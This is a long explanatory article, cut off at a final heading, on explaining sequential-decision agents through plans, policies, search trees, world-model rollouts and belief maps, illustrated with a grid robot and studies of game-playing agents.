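# Explaining an agent's behaviour through its plans and action sequences

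## What is the difference between showing a plan and showing a policy?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to achieve an objective. Many agents make a long series of choices, each depending on the ones before it, as when a delivery robot crosses a building, a program plays Go, or a controller reconfigures a power network over an afternoon. People who use such an agent, or who are responsible for what it does, want to know what it is going to do and why. An explainer can show them the agent's policy or its plan. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every possible state. A plan is a sequence of actions, sometimes with branches, for the agent to take from one particular state.

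Agents of this kind come from two research fields. In automated planning, researchers write down what each action does and have a program search for a sequence that reaches a goal. In reinforcement learning, the agent improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Planners usually produce plans and learning usually produces policies, but planners that deal with chance produce policies too.

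### The vocabulary

A state describes the agent's situation, and an action is something the agent can do in that state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a numerical reward for that step. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of the states, actions, rewards and dynamics. The dynamics are the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent aims to maximise its expected total reward. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) adds a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes distant rewards count for less in that total.

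*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) defines both terms. A plan is a list of actions ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ that takes the agent from its current state to a goal state at some total cost. A policy is a mapping π from every state s to an action, π(s) = a. A policy therefore specifies what the agent does from any starting state, whereas a plan covers only one. An optimal action sequence is a plan that no other plan from the same state improves on under the agent's own model and objective, and there may be several.

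A plan describes future actions, while a trajectory records the states and actions that actually occurred, in order. A rollout has the same form as a trajectory, but it comes from a simulator or a world model, which is a learned or given model that predicts what happens after each action. Oh also distinguishes real from imagined sequences, and warns that researchers also use "world model" loosely, for predictive structure inside a network that has no separate dynamics function to run forward. Plan fidelity is how closely the agent's later trajectory matches the plan it showed.

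The observer also has a mental model, which is their own idea of how the agent works and what it will do. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) write in *Explicability?* that this model can include beliefs about the agent's current state, its goals, its capabilities and even its reward function. If the observer is wrong about any of these, a good plan can look odd.

### A robot on a small grid

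Take a robot on a grid of 5 by 5 cells, written (column, row). It starts at (1,1) and has to reach (1,5). Walls fill (1,3) and (2,3). The robot can move up, down, left or right, each move costs 1, and a move into a wall or off the edge leaves it where it was. Here is one plan, with a dot in every free cell that the plan does not touch:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
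| Row 5 | goal | ← | ← | · | · |
| Row 4 | · | · | ↑ | · | · |
| Row 3 | wall | wall | ↑ | · | · |
| Row 2 | · | · | ↑ | · | · |
| Row 1 | start → | → | ↑ | · | · |

The plan in the table moves the robot right twice, up four times, then left twice. No route is shorter than these 8 moves, because the robot has to get past row 3 in column 3 or further out. Nine routes take exactly 8 moves, since there are three ways from the start to (3,2), one way from there up to (3,4), and three ways from there to the goal. All nine are optimal, and nothing in the robot's objective favours the one in the table over the other eight.

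A plan specifies less of the robot's behaviour than a policy does. The grid has 23 free cells, and the robot needs no instruction at the goal, so a deterministic policy must specify an action for 22 cells. With four actions available in each, there are 4²², or about 17.6 trillion, such policies. The plan never enters a cell twice, so it fixes one action in each of 8 cells and leaves the other 14 unspecified. That leaves 4¹⁴, or about 268 million, policies consistent with the plan. Some of them would take the robot to the goal from anywhere on the grid, while others would send it from (4,3) to the right-hand edge and keep it there, pushing at the boundary. Someone who has seen only the plan cannot tell which of these policies the robot follows.

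### The case for the plan

On this count the policy seems a much better explanation, yet most people would rather have the plan, partly because it takes less work to read. To find out from a policy where the robot will go, the reader has to look up the action for (1,1), work out which cell it leads to, look up the action there, and so on for eight steps. A plan already lists those actions in order.

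This matters more as problems get bigger. Ginsberg's 1989 polemic *Universal Planning* uses the example of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". A table that gives an action for every arrangement of the blocks needs more than 9! = 362,880 entries, but a plan never needs more than 18 moves, since one can always put every block on the table and then stack them in order.

A plan also shows what an action is for. The robot's first two moves take it away from its target column, so the policy entry "in (1,1), go right" looks like a mistake by itself. The plan shows that it starts a detour, because four moves up and two to the left follow. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, point out that the answer to "Why did you do that?" is often that action A makes a later action B possible. In their example from electricity supply, a planner reversed the current through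 a transformer early in the afternoon because the network would be too heavily loaded to reconfigure during the evening peak.

Explaining a single decision doesn't reveal the plan behind it. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2026 overview by Baier, Keane and colleagues, considers feature attribution, a family of methods that score how much each part of an input influenced a network's output. Applied to a policy network, such a method may reveal which features led to an action, but it does not show how the action serves the long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle the consequences.

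Still, a bare list of actions gives only a hint of their purpose. The reader of the robot's plan needs a map to connect the detour with the wall. Planning researchers make such connections explicit with causal links, each of which records that one action brings about a condition that a later action needs. The 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues describes explanations that follow a chain of these links from the action being explained to the goal.

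### The case for the policy

Suppose a gust of wind catches the robot in (3,3), halfway along its path, and pushes it to (4,3). The remaining moves in its plan are up, up, left, left. If the robot makes those moves anyway, it ends in (2,5), one cell short of the goal. If it computes a new plan, it reaches the goal in five moves. If it is one of the badly behaved robots among the 268 million, it may never get there. The plan contains nothing about (4,3), so it gives no reason to expect any one of these outcomes, whereas a policy has an entry for that cell.

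In the 1980s, planning researchers argued over whether to build agents that follow plans or policies. In 1987 Schoppers, in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed that a planner should specify reactions to all the situations it could anticipate, instead of committing itself to one course of events. Schoppers called the result a universal plan, but it is a policy. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* defines it as a function from states to actions, which determines the next action after each step. Schoppers illustrated the idea with a robot stacking blocks in a room where a baby wanders about and knocks them over.

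Ginsberg answered with a counting argument. An agent with n independent on-off sensors can face 2ⁿ situations, which is about a billion for thirty sensors. The number of possible universal plans grows so fast with n that storing a typical one takes a circuit of exponential size. Ginsberg concluded that an agent cannot precompute its response to every situation, and should prepare for the likely ones and replan when something unlikely happens.

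This argument is dated as a claim about what machines can do, because trained neural networks now act as policies over state spaces too large for any table. The table's size is more of a problem for people, who would have to read it.

However, as Ginsberg saw, this argument has a gap, because the count concerns typical policies and the useful ones may be unusually regular. In the grid, a rule with three clauses covers all 22 cells. The robot goes left in the top row, right in the four cells directly below the wall, in columns 1 and 2, and up everywhere else. This rule agrees with the plan in the table and brings the robot home by a shortest route from every free cell. Counting entries therefore overstates how hard such a policy is to read, provided that someone can find the short rule.

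Much research on explaining policies amounts to a search for such rules. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, group states into abstract states and draw the policy as a graph, with an arrow for each transition an action causes. A reader can follow the arrows to look for loops or predict where the agent will go. But training a neural network does not guarantee that its policy can be described both briefly and faithfully, so a summary may have to be long or misdescribe what the agent does in some states.

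### Branches and length

A plan that branches can cover some of the situations that a single sequence of actions leaves out. Such a plan, called a contingent or conditional plan, contains instructions of the form "if this happens, do that". *Planning for Contingencies* describes how a planner named Cassandra builds one. Cassandra extends an ordinary plan until a step depends on an outcome it cannot predict, then copies its overall goal for each possible outcome and plans a separate branch for each copy.

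Suppose the floor at (3,3) on the grid is wet, so that a robot moving up from (3,2) sometimes slides on into (4,3). The plan can cover this with one extra line: if you are in (4,3), go left and carry on. It now fixes 9 cells, and the number of policies that agree with it falls from 268 million to 67 million. That is still a vast number, but the count weights all cells equally, and a branch is most useful when it covers a cell where the robot has a real chance of ending up by accident, as this one does.

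Conditional plans can become very large. *Robust Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2013) describes a conditional plan as a tree in which every path from the root is an ordinary linear plan, and notes that the tree to be searched grows exponentially with depth. If each of the robot's 8 moves could turn out in two ways, the tree could contain 2⁸ = 256 paths. The paper's planner cuts the tree off at a fixed depth, so the resulting plan doesn't specify what to do beyond that point. If a conditional plan has a branch for every possible outcome, it becomes a policy for all the states the agent can reach, and it is no easier to read than a policy.

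Even a plan without branches can be hard to understand. Baier and colleagues note that plans in classical planning, the simplest setting, can run to hundreds or thousands of steps and are not trivial to communicate. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (2014) argues that a plan of exponential size is almost impossible for an engineer to analyse, and that a compact explanation of it may be what the engineer actually wanted. It gives the example of a plan that consists almost entirely of two alternating kinds of action, which a simple loop could replace. The robot's plan can be shortened in the same way, to "right to column 3, up to the top, left to the goal". Plans without such regularity need other methods. The 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues covers several, including extracting subgoals, dropping unimportant features of the state, and narrating a robot's route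 at a chosen level of detail.

### Inspecting, testing and correcting

People do at least three different things with a plan, and what they need from it differs each time.

People sometimes check a plan by reading it. A caretaker who reads that the robot will pass through (3,5) may remember that somebody left a trolley there. The caretaker needs a readable plan and a map, but doesn't need to know how the robot produced the plan.

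A person can also use a plan to test their own understanding of the robot, by predicting what it will do and comparing the prediction with the plan. What they learn from this depends on what they already knew. Someone who knows the walls and the goal, and knows that the robot takes a shortest route, has only nine candidate routes to consider, and the plan picks out one of them. Guessing a different one of the nine doesn't show a misunderstanding, because the robot had no reason to prefer either route. Without the plan, the same person could watch the robot and rule out routes as it moves. Six candidates remain after the first move and three after the second, and those three remain until the sixth move, when the robot enters the top row at (3,5). Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues call a plan more predictable the fewer continuations its opening leaves possible, given a known goal. By that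 measure, this plan is not very predictable until near the end.

The test becomes more specific when the person proposes an alternative, which researchers call a foil, by asking why the agent should go right first instead of up. The answer here is that going up, right, right and then on through column 3 would have been equally good.

A plan alone doesn't correct a user's mistaken belief. Suppose a user knows about the wall at (1,3) but believes that (2,3) is free. They expect six moves (right, up, up, up, up, left), so the robot's eight look wasteful. The plan reveals the disagreement but doesn't resolve it, since the user may conclude that the robot is faulty or that it avoids (2,3) for some other reason. Telling the user that (2,3) is a wall makes the eight-move route optimal in their model too. This is model reconciliation, which means giving the user the facts about the agent's task model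 that make its plan look right to them as well. To choose those facts, the explainer needs a user model, which is a formal assumption about what the person believes or will infer from an explanation.

According to *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, a report by Baier, Keane and colleagues on a 2024 seminar of planning researchers, a user who has understood a solution should be able to explain it to others, recognise when the approach might fail, and modify the plan sensibly when needed. A single unbranched plan does little to help users foresee failures, because failures tend to begin in the states it leaves out. Experiments are needed to show how far plans help people in practice.

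### Two traditions

Baier and colleagues trace explanation in planning back to systems from around 1990 that reused old plans for new problems and stored, with many of the plans, an account of why each was valid. These accounts were largely for the system's own use, since they could be used to work out which parts of a plan would still hold when circumstances changed.

Explanation for human users became a research programme of its own after DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched an explainable AI initiative focused mainly on machine learning. Fox and colleagues responded in 2017 that planning already had an advantage because a planner works from an explicit model of its domain. By convention, that model describes "what can be done, not how to do it", so a user can follow it without knowing how the planner searches. They listed six questions that an explainable planner should answer,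 from "Why did you do that?" to "Why do I not need to replan at this point?". They also distinguished helping someone make sense of a plan from explaining why the planner made the choices it did.

In reinforcement learning, designers can compute the best policy directly if they know the dynamics and rewards and can list every state in a table. Usually they do not know the world model and have to learn a policy from experience, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. The learned policy is often a neural network, with no goal description or list of steps. Early researchers tried to find which inputs had driven an action, much as others did for image classifiers. Later researchers built rules or finite-state machines that imitate the whole policy, or showed the agent's behaviour in a few selected states. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews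 more than 250 papers and sorts them by what they explain: the policy, a particular sequence of interactions with the environment, or a single action.

Baier and colleagues think researchers in reinforcement learning and planning have each neglected what the other field does well. Reinforcement learning researchers have worked hard at communicating complicated behaviour, while planning researchers have done much less of this, although their solutions can be just as complicated. Planning researchers have developed model reconciliation, but hardly anyone has applied it to reinforcement learning, where users misunderstand the task just as easily. According to the seminar report, explanations of isolated actions do not address the full complexity of sequential decisions, and summaries of entire policies are "often too high-level to be helpful". Plans appeal partly because they fall between the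 two.

Baier and colleagues also hold that every explanation method they reviewed could in principle be used in the neighbouring fields. That seems too optimistic, at least for methods that start from a plan. A planner produces a plan that can be shown, but a network trained to map states to actions may not contain one.

Their overview describes another difficulty specific to plans. An agent usually decides on a plan before executing it, and in between, something its model did not include may happen, or the agent may change its mind. The user then has an explanation of a plan the agent no longer intends to follow, and somebody has to explain the change. A fixed policy largely avoids this problem. When the wind pushes the robot into (4,3), the robot has nothing to revise, because the policy already specifies an action for (4,3).

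## How is a plan obtained from an agent that searches or simulates?

A classical planner returns a list of actions, such as the grid robot's eight moves, so an explainer only has to print it. Many other agents pick one action at a time. To get a sequence from them, an explainer can read one from the tree that a search program builds, run the agent forward inside the agent's own world model, or look up what the agent did in the past.

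Some of these sequences are more informative than others about what the agent is trying to do. A sequence shows the agent's intention, in a modest sense of the word, if the agent worked it out to choose its action, but only a habit if someone derived it from the agent's usual behaviour. The planner's list shows an intention, because the robot would have gone another way if the list had been different.

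### The most visited line in a search tree

AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi, uses Monte Carlo tree search. Go has up to 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so no program can examine them all. The search grows a tree selectively, with the current position at the root and an edge for each move it has considered. *AlphaViT* (2024) describes each edge in AlphaZero as storing a visit count N, the total value W of the results obtained through it, the mean value Q = W/N, and a probability that a neural network assigned to the move in advance. The program repeats a cycle of four steps, typically 5,000 times for each move it plays, according to *Multi-primitive in-memory computing for Monte Carlo tree search* (2026).

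The cycle begins with selection. The program walks down the tree from the root and at each position takes the move with the highest score. A common scoring rule, UCB1, adds a bonus for moves that the search has neglected:

score = Q + C √(ln N_parent / N)

N_parent is the number of visits to the position, N is the number of visits to the move, and C is a constant that sets the size of the bonus. Suppose the program has visited a position 100 times. It tried move A 80 times and won 60% of the resulting games, and tried move B 20 times and won 40%. With C = 1, A scores 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and B scores 0.40 + 0.48 = 0.88, so the program tries B next, although A has the higher win rate. If B keeps winning 40% of the time, its score falls below A's after four more visits and the program goes back to A.

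When the walk reaches a position with untried moves, the program adds a new position to the tree (expansion). It then estimates how good that position is (evaluation). *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) describes doing this with either a simulated game played to the end or a trained neural network. Finally, the program goes back up the path to the root, adding one visit and the new result to every edge on the way (backup).

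When the search budget runs out, the program usually plays the root move with the most visits. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Based Tactical Maneuvering* (2020) calls this move the "robust child" and the move with the highest win rate the "max child". A high win rate can rest on very little evidence, such as three wins in three games, whereas a move with 3,000 visits has kept a good score while the search explored alternatives.

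An explainer gets a plan by taking the most visited move at the root, then the most visited reply, and so on down the tree. In a two-player game, every other move belongs to the opponent, so the plan is partly a forecast of what the opponent will do. The method also works with chance events and learned models, as *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) points out. If an action can have several outcomes, the plan can follow only one of them.

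The program isn't committed to this line, because it searches again from the new position after each move, and another 5,000 iterations may favour a different one. The line can still reasonably be called a plan, or a revisable intention, because it explains much of the choice the program has just made. Backup normally averages the results of all simulations that passed through a move, and more of those results came from the most visited continuation than from any other. How often agents keep to such plans is an empirical question.

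Later moves in the line are also much less reliable than early ones, because the search visits them less often. If the most-visited move at every position gets 60% of the visits there, then out of 5,000 iterations the first move gets 3,000 visits and the tenth gets about 30. An explainer could cut the line off where the visit counts become low, or print the counts next to the moves.

### Looking for flaws in the tree

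Besides the agent's best line, a search tree holds the alternatives the agent rejected and the states it predicted, and a person can check these for mistakes. Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* with an agent for Tug of War, a strategy game their group built on the StarCraft 2 engine. Two players face each other across a map with a top and a bottom lane. Before each 30-second wave, a player may buy buildings in one lane. The buildings produce soldiers, which march across the map by themselves and attack the enemy's base.

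The agent has three learned components. One ranks the possible purchases, another predicts the state of the game after the next wave, and the third estimates the probability of winning from a given state. For the coming wave the agent considers 20 purchases of its own and 10 by the opponent, and for the wave after that 5 and 3. This makes 20 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 possible futures. The agent chooses its purchase by minimax, assuming the opponent will make the reply that is worst for the agent. The decision depends more directly on the plan under minimax than under averaging, because the value of the chosen purchase is the value of the state at the end of the best line of play. A wrong prediction on that line therefore makes the agent's reason for the purchase wrong too.

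Five people took part in the study, three who had developed the system's software and two who had designed the agent and its training. They worked together for about four hours over several sessions, on 13 games that the agent had lost. They could replay a game, stop at any decision and see a graph of the estimated win probabilities for all 20 purchases. When they opened the tree, it first showed only the best line, as a row of pictures of the current state, both players' purchases, the predicted state, and so on for the second wave. They could then expand the alternatives.

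Several of the flaws they found were in the agent's predictions of the next state. In one case, the agent predicted that a badly damaged base would regain health, which the rules don't allow. In another, it predicted that the opponent would have two soldiers of a type for which the opponent had no building. They also found two predicted futures in which both players had bought only in the top lane, yet the numbers of soldiers in the bottom lane differed.

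The agent's estimates of who would win were also flawed. It predicted that its own base would be destroyed, then predicted another wave after this defeat and still gave itself some chance of winning. In a different tree, two nearly identical lines of play led to nearly identical states, but the agent expected to win in the top lane in one and in the bottom lane in the other.

The two soldier counts and the two contradictory forecasts look wrong only when seen side by side. Someone who had seen only the best line would have missed them, so reducing a tree to a plan can hide such errors.

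Nobody can read 3,000 futures for every decision, so the team had to work out where to look. Lam and colleagues compare an unguided search to looking for a needle in a haystack. Early decisions were not useful to examine because almost every purchase had the same estimated chance of winning. More useful were decisions just before a sudden drop in the estimate, or where the estimates varied a lot between purchases. After finding the health error by eye, the team wrote a script to look for others like it, and found that the agent had made this error shortly before its defeat in four of six lost games.

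The study shows that people can find flaws this way, but not how many they would miss, because nobody knew how many flaws there were. The participants had also built the agent themselves. Two follow-ups with the same game help with these limits. One of them, *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022), turned the script into a general tool for writing rules that the agent's predictions should never break. In a single lost game of 29 decisions, the enemy's top base gained health in 26,540 of the 103,520 predicted transitions, about a quarter. The agent still won 80 to 90% of its games against various opponents that did no planning, so a flaw in the tree is not necessarily why it lost the game. Seven graduate students new to the game wrote 126 rules in two-hour sessions, and only 16 were mistaken.

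Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, gave a much smaller display to 65 people who knew strategy games but had never taken a course in AI. For each of two decisions, participants saw 5 of the 20 purchases: the best two, the middle one and the worst two. The displays contained ten known bugs, some of which the researchers had exaggerated to make them easier to notice. Participants who searched however they liked located and described 8% of the bugs on average, compared with 23% for those who followed a structured review. The review required them to finish one row before starting the next, and to explain what the agent had done, why, and what they would change. Cutting down the tree did not make its errors obvious, but the structured review helped people find them.

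All of this depends on states that people can read. The Tug of War agent searched over counts of soldiers and the health of bases. Some agents, such as AlphaZero's successor MuZero, instead search over latent states, which are lists of numbers that a network has learned to use but that have no obvious meaning to people. An explainer can display the action sequences in these agents' search trees, but has to translate the predicted consequences before people can understand them.

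### Rollouts in a learned world model

Dreamer, a family of reinforcement learning agents, also works with latent states, but it has a decoder that can turn them back into images. *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language* (Barker and Leonetti, 2026) describes how Dreamer produces a rollout. The policy chooses an action for the current latent state, and the world model predicts the next latent state without any new observation. The policy then chooses an action for the predicted state, and the process can repeat any number of times.

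Dreamer needs this loop for training because its policy learns by trial and error inside the world model. When the trained agent acts, the policy maps the current latent state directly to an action. An explainer that runs the loop afterwards therefore performs a computation that the agent did not use for its decision. By the test above, the rollout shows a habit, projected into the future by the agent's own model. Unlike a list of past actions, it shows the user what the model predicts will happen. If the grid robot's rollout passes through the wall at (2,3), the user knows that the robot's model is wrong about the wall.

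*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning through Introspective Explanations* (Wenninghoff, 2024) proposes showing such rollouts to developers and describes a prototype built on DreamerV3. The explainer starts from one or more past steps and runs the loop. After every step, it also predicts the reward and stops if the new state counts as a goal state. A developer can look first at the predicted goal, such as a car that has turned right at a crossing, and then at the whole path if the goal alone isn't enough.

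The prototype's pictures are blurred and only 64 by 64 pixels. A more serious problem is that the imagined world doesn't persist, so if the agent imagines walking in a circle, the place it returns to may have changed. Wenninghoff expects this to cause trouble in mazes and route planning, where people would especially want to see a plan. Wenninghoff attributes the problem to current world models rather than to this form of explanation, but that doesn't help a developer who has to judge a route from the pictures. Early in training, the explainer may also fail to find a path to the goal.

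Wenninghoff also hopes that rollouts will help developers tell an agent that pursues a goal from one that acts at random, even when the agent does no planning before it acts. That seems plausible, but rollouts can't show that the agent plans, because a purely reactive policy in a good world model will also produce a rollout that ends at the goal. The 2024 paper describes a study with expert users as the next step but has no results from one.

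Long rollouts can also become inaccurate. *DMWM* (2025) explains that models like Dreamer can be accurate one step ahead, but small errors grow with each step until the imagined states are far from the real ones. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) measured a related loss in a driving task with a probe, a small classifier that reads task-relevant information from latent states. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.85 on states that included a current observation, but its score on imagined states fell to 0.71 over 15 steps. The planner's own measure of uncertainty scored 0.52 at detecting obstacles, so it gave no warning. Such a rollout may show a clear road because its imagined states no longer represent the obstacle.

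Wenninghoff and Schwammberger (2025), in *Interpretable World Model Imaginations as Deep Reinforcement Learning Explanation*, use the agent's prediction errors to try to locate the cause of a failure. Their method compares each step of an observed trajectory with the agent's predictions of states, actions, rewards and values (a value is an estimate of all the reward still to come). Suppose the grid robot fails to reach the goal. If its model predicted that moving up from (3,2) would take it to (3,3) but it landed somewhere else, the fault may lie in the world model. If it landed where predicted but received a different reward, the reward prediction was wrong. If the states and rewards were both as predicted, but the robot had assigned a high value to a corner from which it never reached the goal, the value estimate was wrong.

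Wenninghoff and Schwammberger demonstrated the method on several goal-oriented tasks. It looks more useful to a developer than a video of the predicted future, because each diagnosis identifies a component that the developer can retrain. The method needs some care in environments with chance events, since even a good model will fail to predict a random slip.

Barker and Leonetti translate the rollout into words. While Dreamer trains in a simulator, a rule-based narrator describes what happened in each short stretch, and a second network learns to produce that description from the latent states alone. Before the agent acts, the network can then describe an imagined sequence of 16 steps, including the expected results of the actions. If the description is false, Barker and Leonetti cannot tell whether the world model made a bad prediction or the network mistranslated a good one. The same problem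 arises when a decoder produces a wrong picture. When outcomes depend on chance, they translate 30 rollouts from the same starting state, so that an outcome with a probability of one half should appear in about half of the descriptions.

An explainer can also start the loop from a changed situation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) proposes using world models to show non-experts how they could influence the agent.

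### Sequences from past behaviour

Many trained agents have neither a search tree nor a world model. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) write that a typical trained agent "does not explicitly reason about its future to select actions". They obtain a sequence from the agent's history, using a program that counts how often the agent took each action in each state and which state came next. The program then draws a graph with states as nodes and the observed transitions as arrows. The likelihood of a step is the proportion of times the agent chose that action in that state, multiplied by the proportion of times the action led to that next state.

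The program then picks a bad state to start from, one whose value is no higher than that of any state that can follow it. The possible end points are states whose value is at least as high as that of any state that can follow them. A variant of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the best path through a graph, finds the most likely path to each end point. The program keeps the path with the highest product of likelihood and final value. In Frogger, a video game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river, such a sequence can show how the agent gets from danger to safety.

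Sequeira and Gervasio go too far in suggesting that the likelihood of the sequence and its target state can stand for the agent's beliefs and reasons. The program chose the end point, not the agent, so the sequence shows a habit. The sequence may never have occurred, because the graph pools many episodes and a path through it can join steps from different games. Even the most likely path can be unlikely. If each of eight steps has a 90% chance, all eight will happen only 43% of the time. If the counts come from the training period, they also include exploratory moves that the finished agent would no longer make.

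Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, shows users real recordings of the agent in similar situations. Towers calls this a dataset similarity explanation. The method needs a large store of the agent's past observations and actions, and an encoder E that turns an observation into a list of numbers. Towers's encoder does this by compressing the activity inside the agent's own network. To explain a new observation ô, the program finds the stored observation oᵢ with the smallest distance ‖E(oᵢ) − E(ô)‖ and plays the next 50 frames (five seconds) of that recording. It then excludes the frames around the first match and searches again, so the user sees two clips that may continue differently.

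Making the clips requires no knowledge of the game and no change to the agent, and every frame comes from actual play. The clips show what the agent did after a similar moment, which is again a habit. Towers argues that if an agent's policy is fixed, its past behaviour in a similar situation should be a good guide to its present behaviour. This holds only to the extent that frames with similar encodings are also similar in the ways that affect the agent's behaviour. The encoder may produce similar encodings for two frames that differ in the position of one enemy, even when that position determines what the agent does next.

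Towers also describes a "plan explanation", which divides past behaviour into skills, meaning recurring stretches of action with a common purpose, and draws a network of how often one skill follows another. A person labels the skills, and the user sees a clip of the current skill with its label. In the example for the game Breakout, the agent always begins with one particular skill and then usually moves on to another. This is not a plan in the sense used here, because the network shows frequencies over many games and the agent doesn't use it when it plays. The recordings also don't indicate when the agent has met something new, because the similarity search always returns the nearest stored clip, even if none is close.

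## Can an agent trained without a planner have a plan to show?

One common type of agent with neither a search tree nor a world model learns Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state, written Q(s, a), estimates the total discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can. The agent picks the action with the highest Q-value.

If the grid robot had learned in this way, losing 1 for every move with no discounting, moving right and moving up from the start would each have a Q-value of −8. All nine shortest routes begin with one of these moves, but the Q-values don't specify the rest of any route. In a world with chance events, a Q-value of −8 could also mean that the robot was equally likely to need four moves or twelve.

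The learning rule shows where the information gets lost. After each step, the agent adjusts its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, γ is the discount factor, and α is the learning rate. The update uses the value of the next state, but the agent keeps no record of which state it was.

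### Two futures with the same value

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that in general nobody can recover an agent's intended outcomes from its values after training. In their example, an agent can go up or down from its starting state. Each of the two states it can reach offers one action with a reward of 2 and another with a reward of 1, and there are no other rewards. Both first actions therefore have a value of 2, so someone who sees only that number cannot tell whether the agent expects to go up or down.

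The example also shows that similar Q-values can belong to quite different futures, so we can't predict an agent's future from what earlier agents with similar Q-values did. Yau and colleagues conclude that the agent has to collect the missing information while it learns.

### Recording expected states during training

Their remedy is to keep what the Q-value update throws away. Alongside its Q-values, the agent learns a "belief map" H(s, a) for each state and action. The map is a table with an entry for every state and action in the environment, and each entry estimates how often the agent will later take that action in that state, with distant visits counting for less. The agent updates it whenever it updates the Q-value:

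H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

The term 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. This is the Q-learning rule with a visit in place of a reward. Multiplying every entry of the map by the reward for that state and action, and adding up the results, therefore gives the Q-value:

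Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[x, u] · R(x, u), summed over all states x and actions u

Yau and colleagues prove that this holds at every point in training if the agent stores both quantities in tables that start at zero. If the grid robot has settled on the route in the earlier table, its map for "right from (1,1)" contains eight entries of 1, one for each move. Each move has a reward of −1, so the rewards total −8.

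The agent doesn't consult the map when it acts, so the map doesn't show an intention in the sense used earlier. But it comes closer to the agent's reasons than a list of habits does, because it accounts exactly for the number that determined the action.

In blackjack, the maps are heat maps over possible hands. For an agent with 10 points against a dealer's 7, the map for drawing a card has a second peak at 20 points, because so many cards are worth ten, and is faint at low totals. This shows that the agent will keep drawing until its total is high. In a game where a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination, the shading first covers several possible routes, with the outward and return journeys overlapping. It shrinks to a single path as the taxi nears its goal.

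As the taxi maps show, the main omission is order. An entry records how often the agent expects to be somewhere, but not when. Discounting gives a little information about timing, since later visits get smaller entries, but with a discount factor of 0.9, an entry of 0.81 could mean a certain visit in two steps or a 90% chance of one in the next step. The maps also don't show which states belong to the same route. All nine of the grid robot's routes share the same stretch of column 3. If the robot kept switching between routes during training, its map would blend them, and nobody could tell from it which beginning went with which end.

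Belief maps also grow quickly with the size of the problem. The taxi game has 500 states and 6 actions, so its Q-table has 3,000 entries, but a full set of belief maps has 3,000 × 3,000, or nine million. For larger problems, a second neural network can learn to approximate the maps, but the proof no longer applies because networks start from random numbers instead of zeros. Yau and colleagues warn that people could then attribute the wrong intention to an agent. They consider the method best suited to small problems that are easy to draw.

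### What a simulator can recover

Yau and colleagues call explanations of this kind impossible after training, but their example shows only that the Q-values alone are not enough. Someone who also knows how the environment works can follow the highest Q-values from state to state and write down the route, except where actions tie for the highest value. A simulator or a learned world model, like the one Dreamer uses for its rollouts, makes this easy.

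However, a rollout shows what the policy would do, which can differ from what the agent learned to expect. Yau and colleagues demonstrate this with a poor blackjack player that learned from a small, fixed set of recorded hands. A simulation deals cards at their true frequencies, but the player's belief map contains far more hands that go over 21, which explains why it stops drawing too early. Running the finished agent would not reveal this mistaken expectation, because it came from the training data.

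For some agents, a simulator may not be necessary. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that the policy of a sufficiently capable agent determines an approximate model of its environment. They consider agents that accept goals as instructions, including sequences of up to n subgoals, and that achieve every such goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. In the proof, they offer the agent a choice between two goals and see which one it pursues. For instance, one could ask the grid robot either to slip at most k times in n attempts on the wet floor or to slip more than k times, with a different first move for each. The value of k at which its choice changes gives an estimate of how often it slips there.

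If the true probability of a transition is P, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a floor makes the robot slip half the time, an agent that handles 51 subgoals with δ = 0.1 gives an estimate of the slip probability that is within about 0.11 of the true value. An explainer could run rollouts in a model obtained this way.

This doesn't refute Yau and colleagues, because their agents learn a single task and cannot take new goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that their result fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. *General agents contain world models* also assumes competence across a wide range of goals, which real agents rarely have. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) therefore considers one transition at a time, using only goals whose success depends on that transition. In any case, information extracted by querying a policy with many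 goals is not a plan that the agent had in advance for its current goal.

### Splitting a value by time

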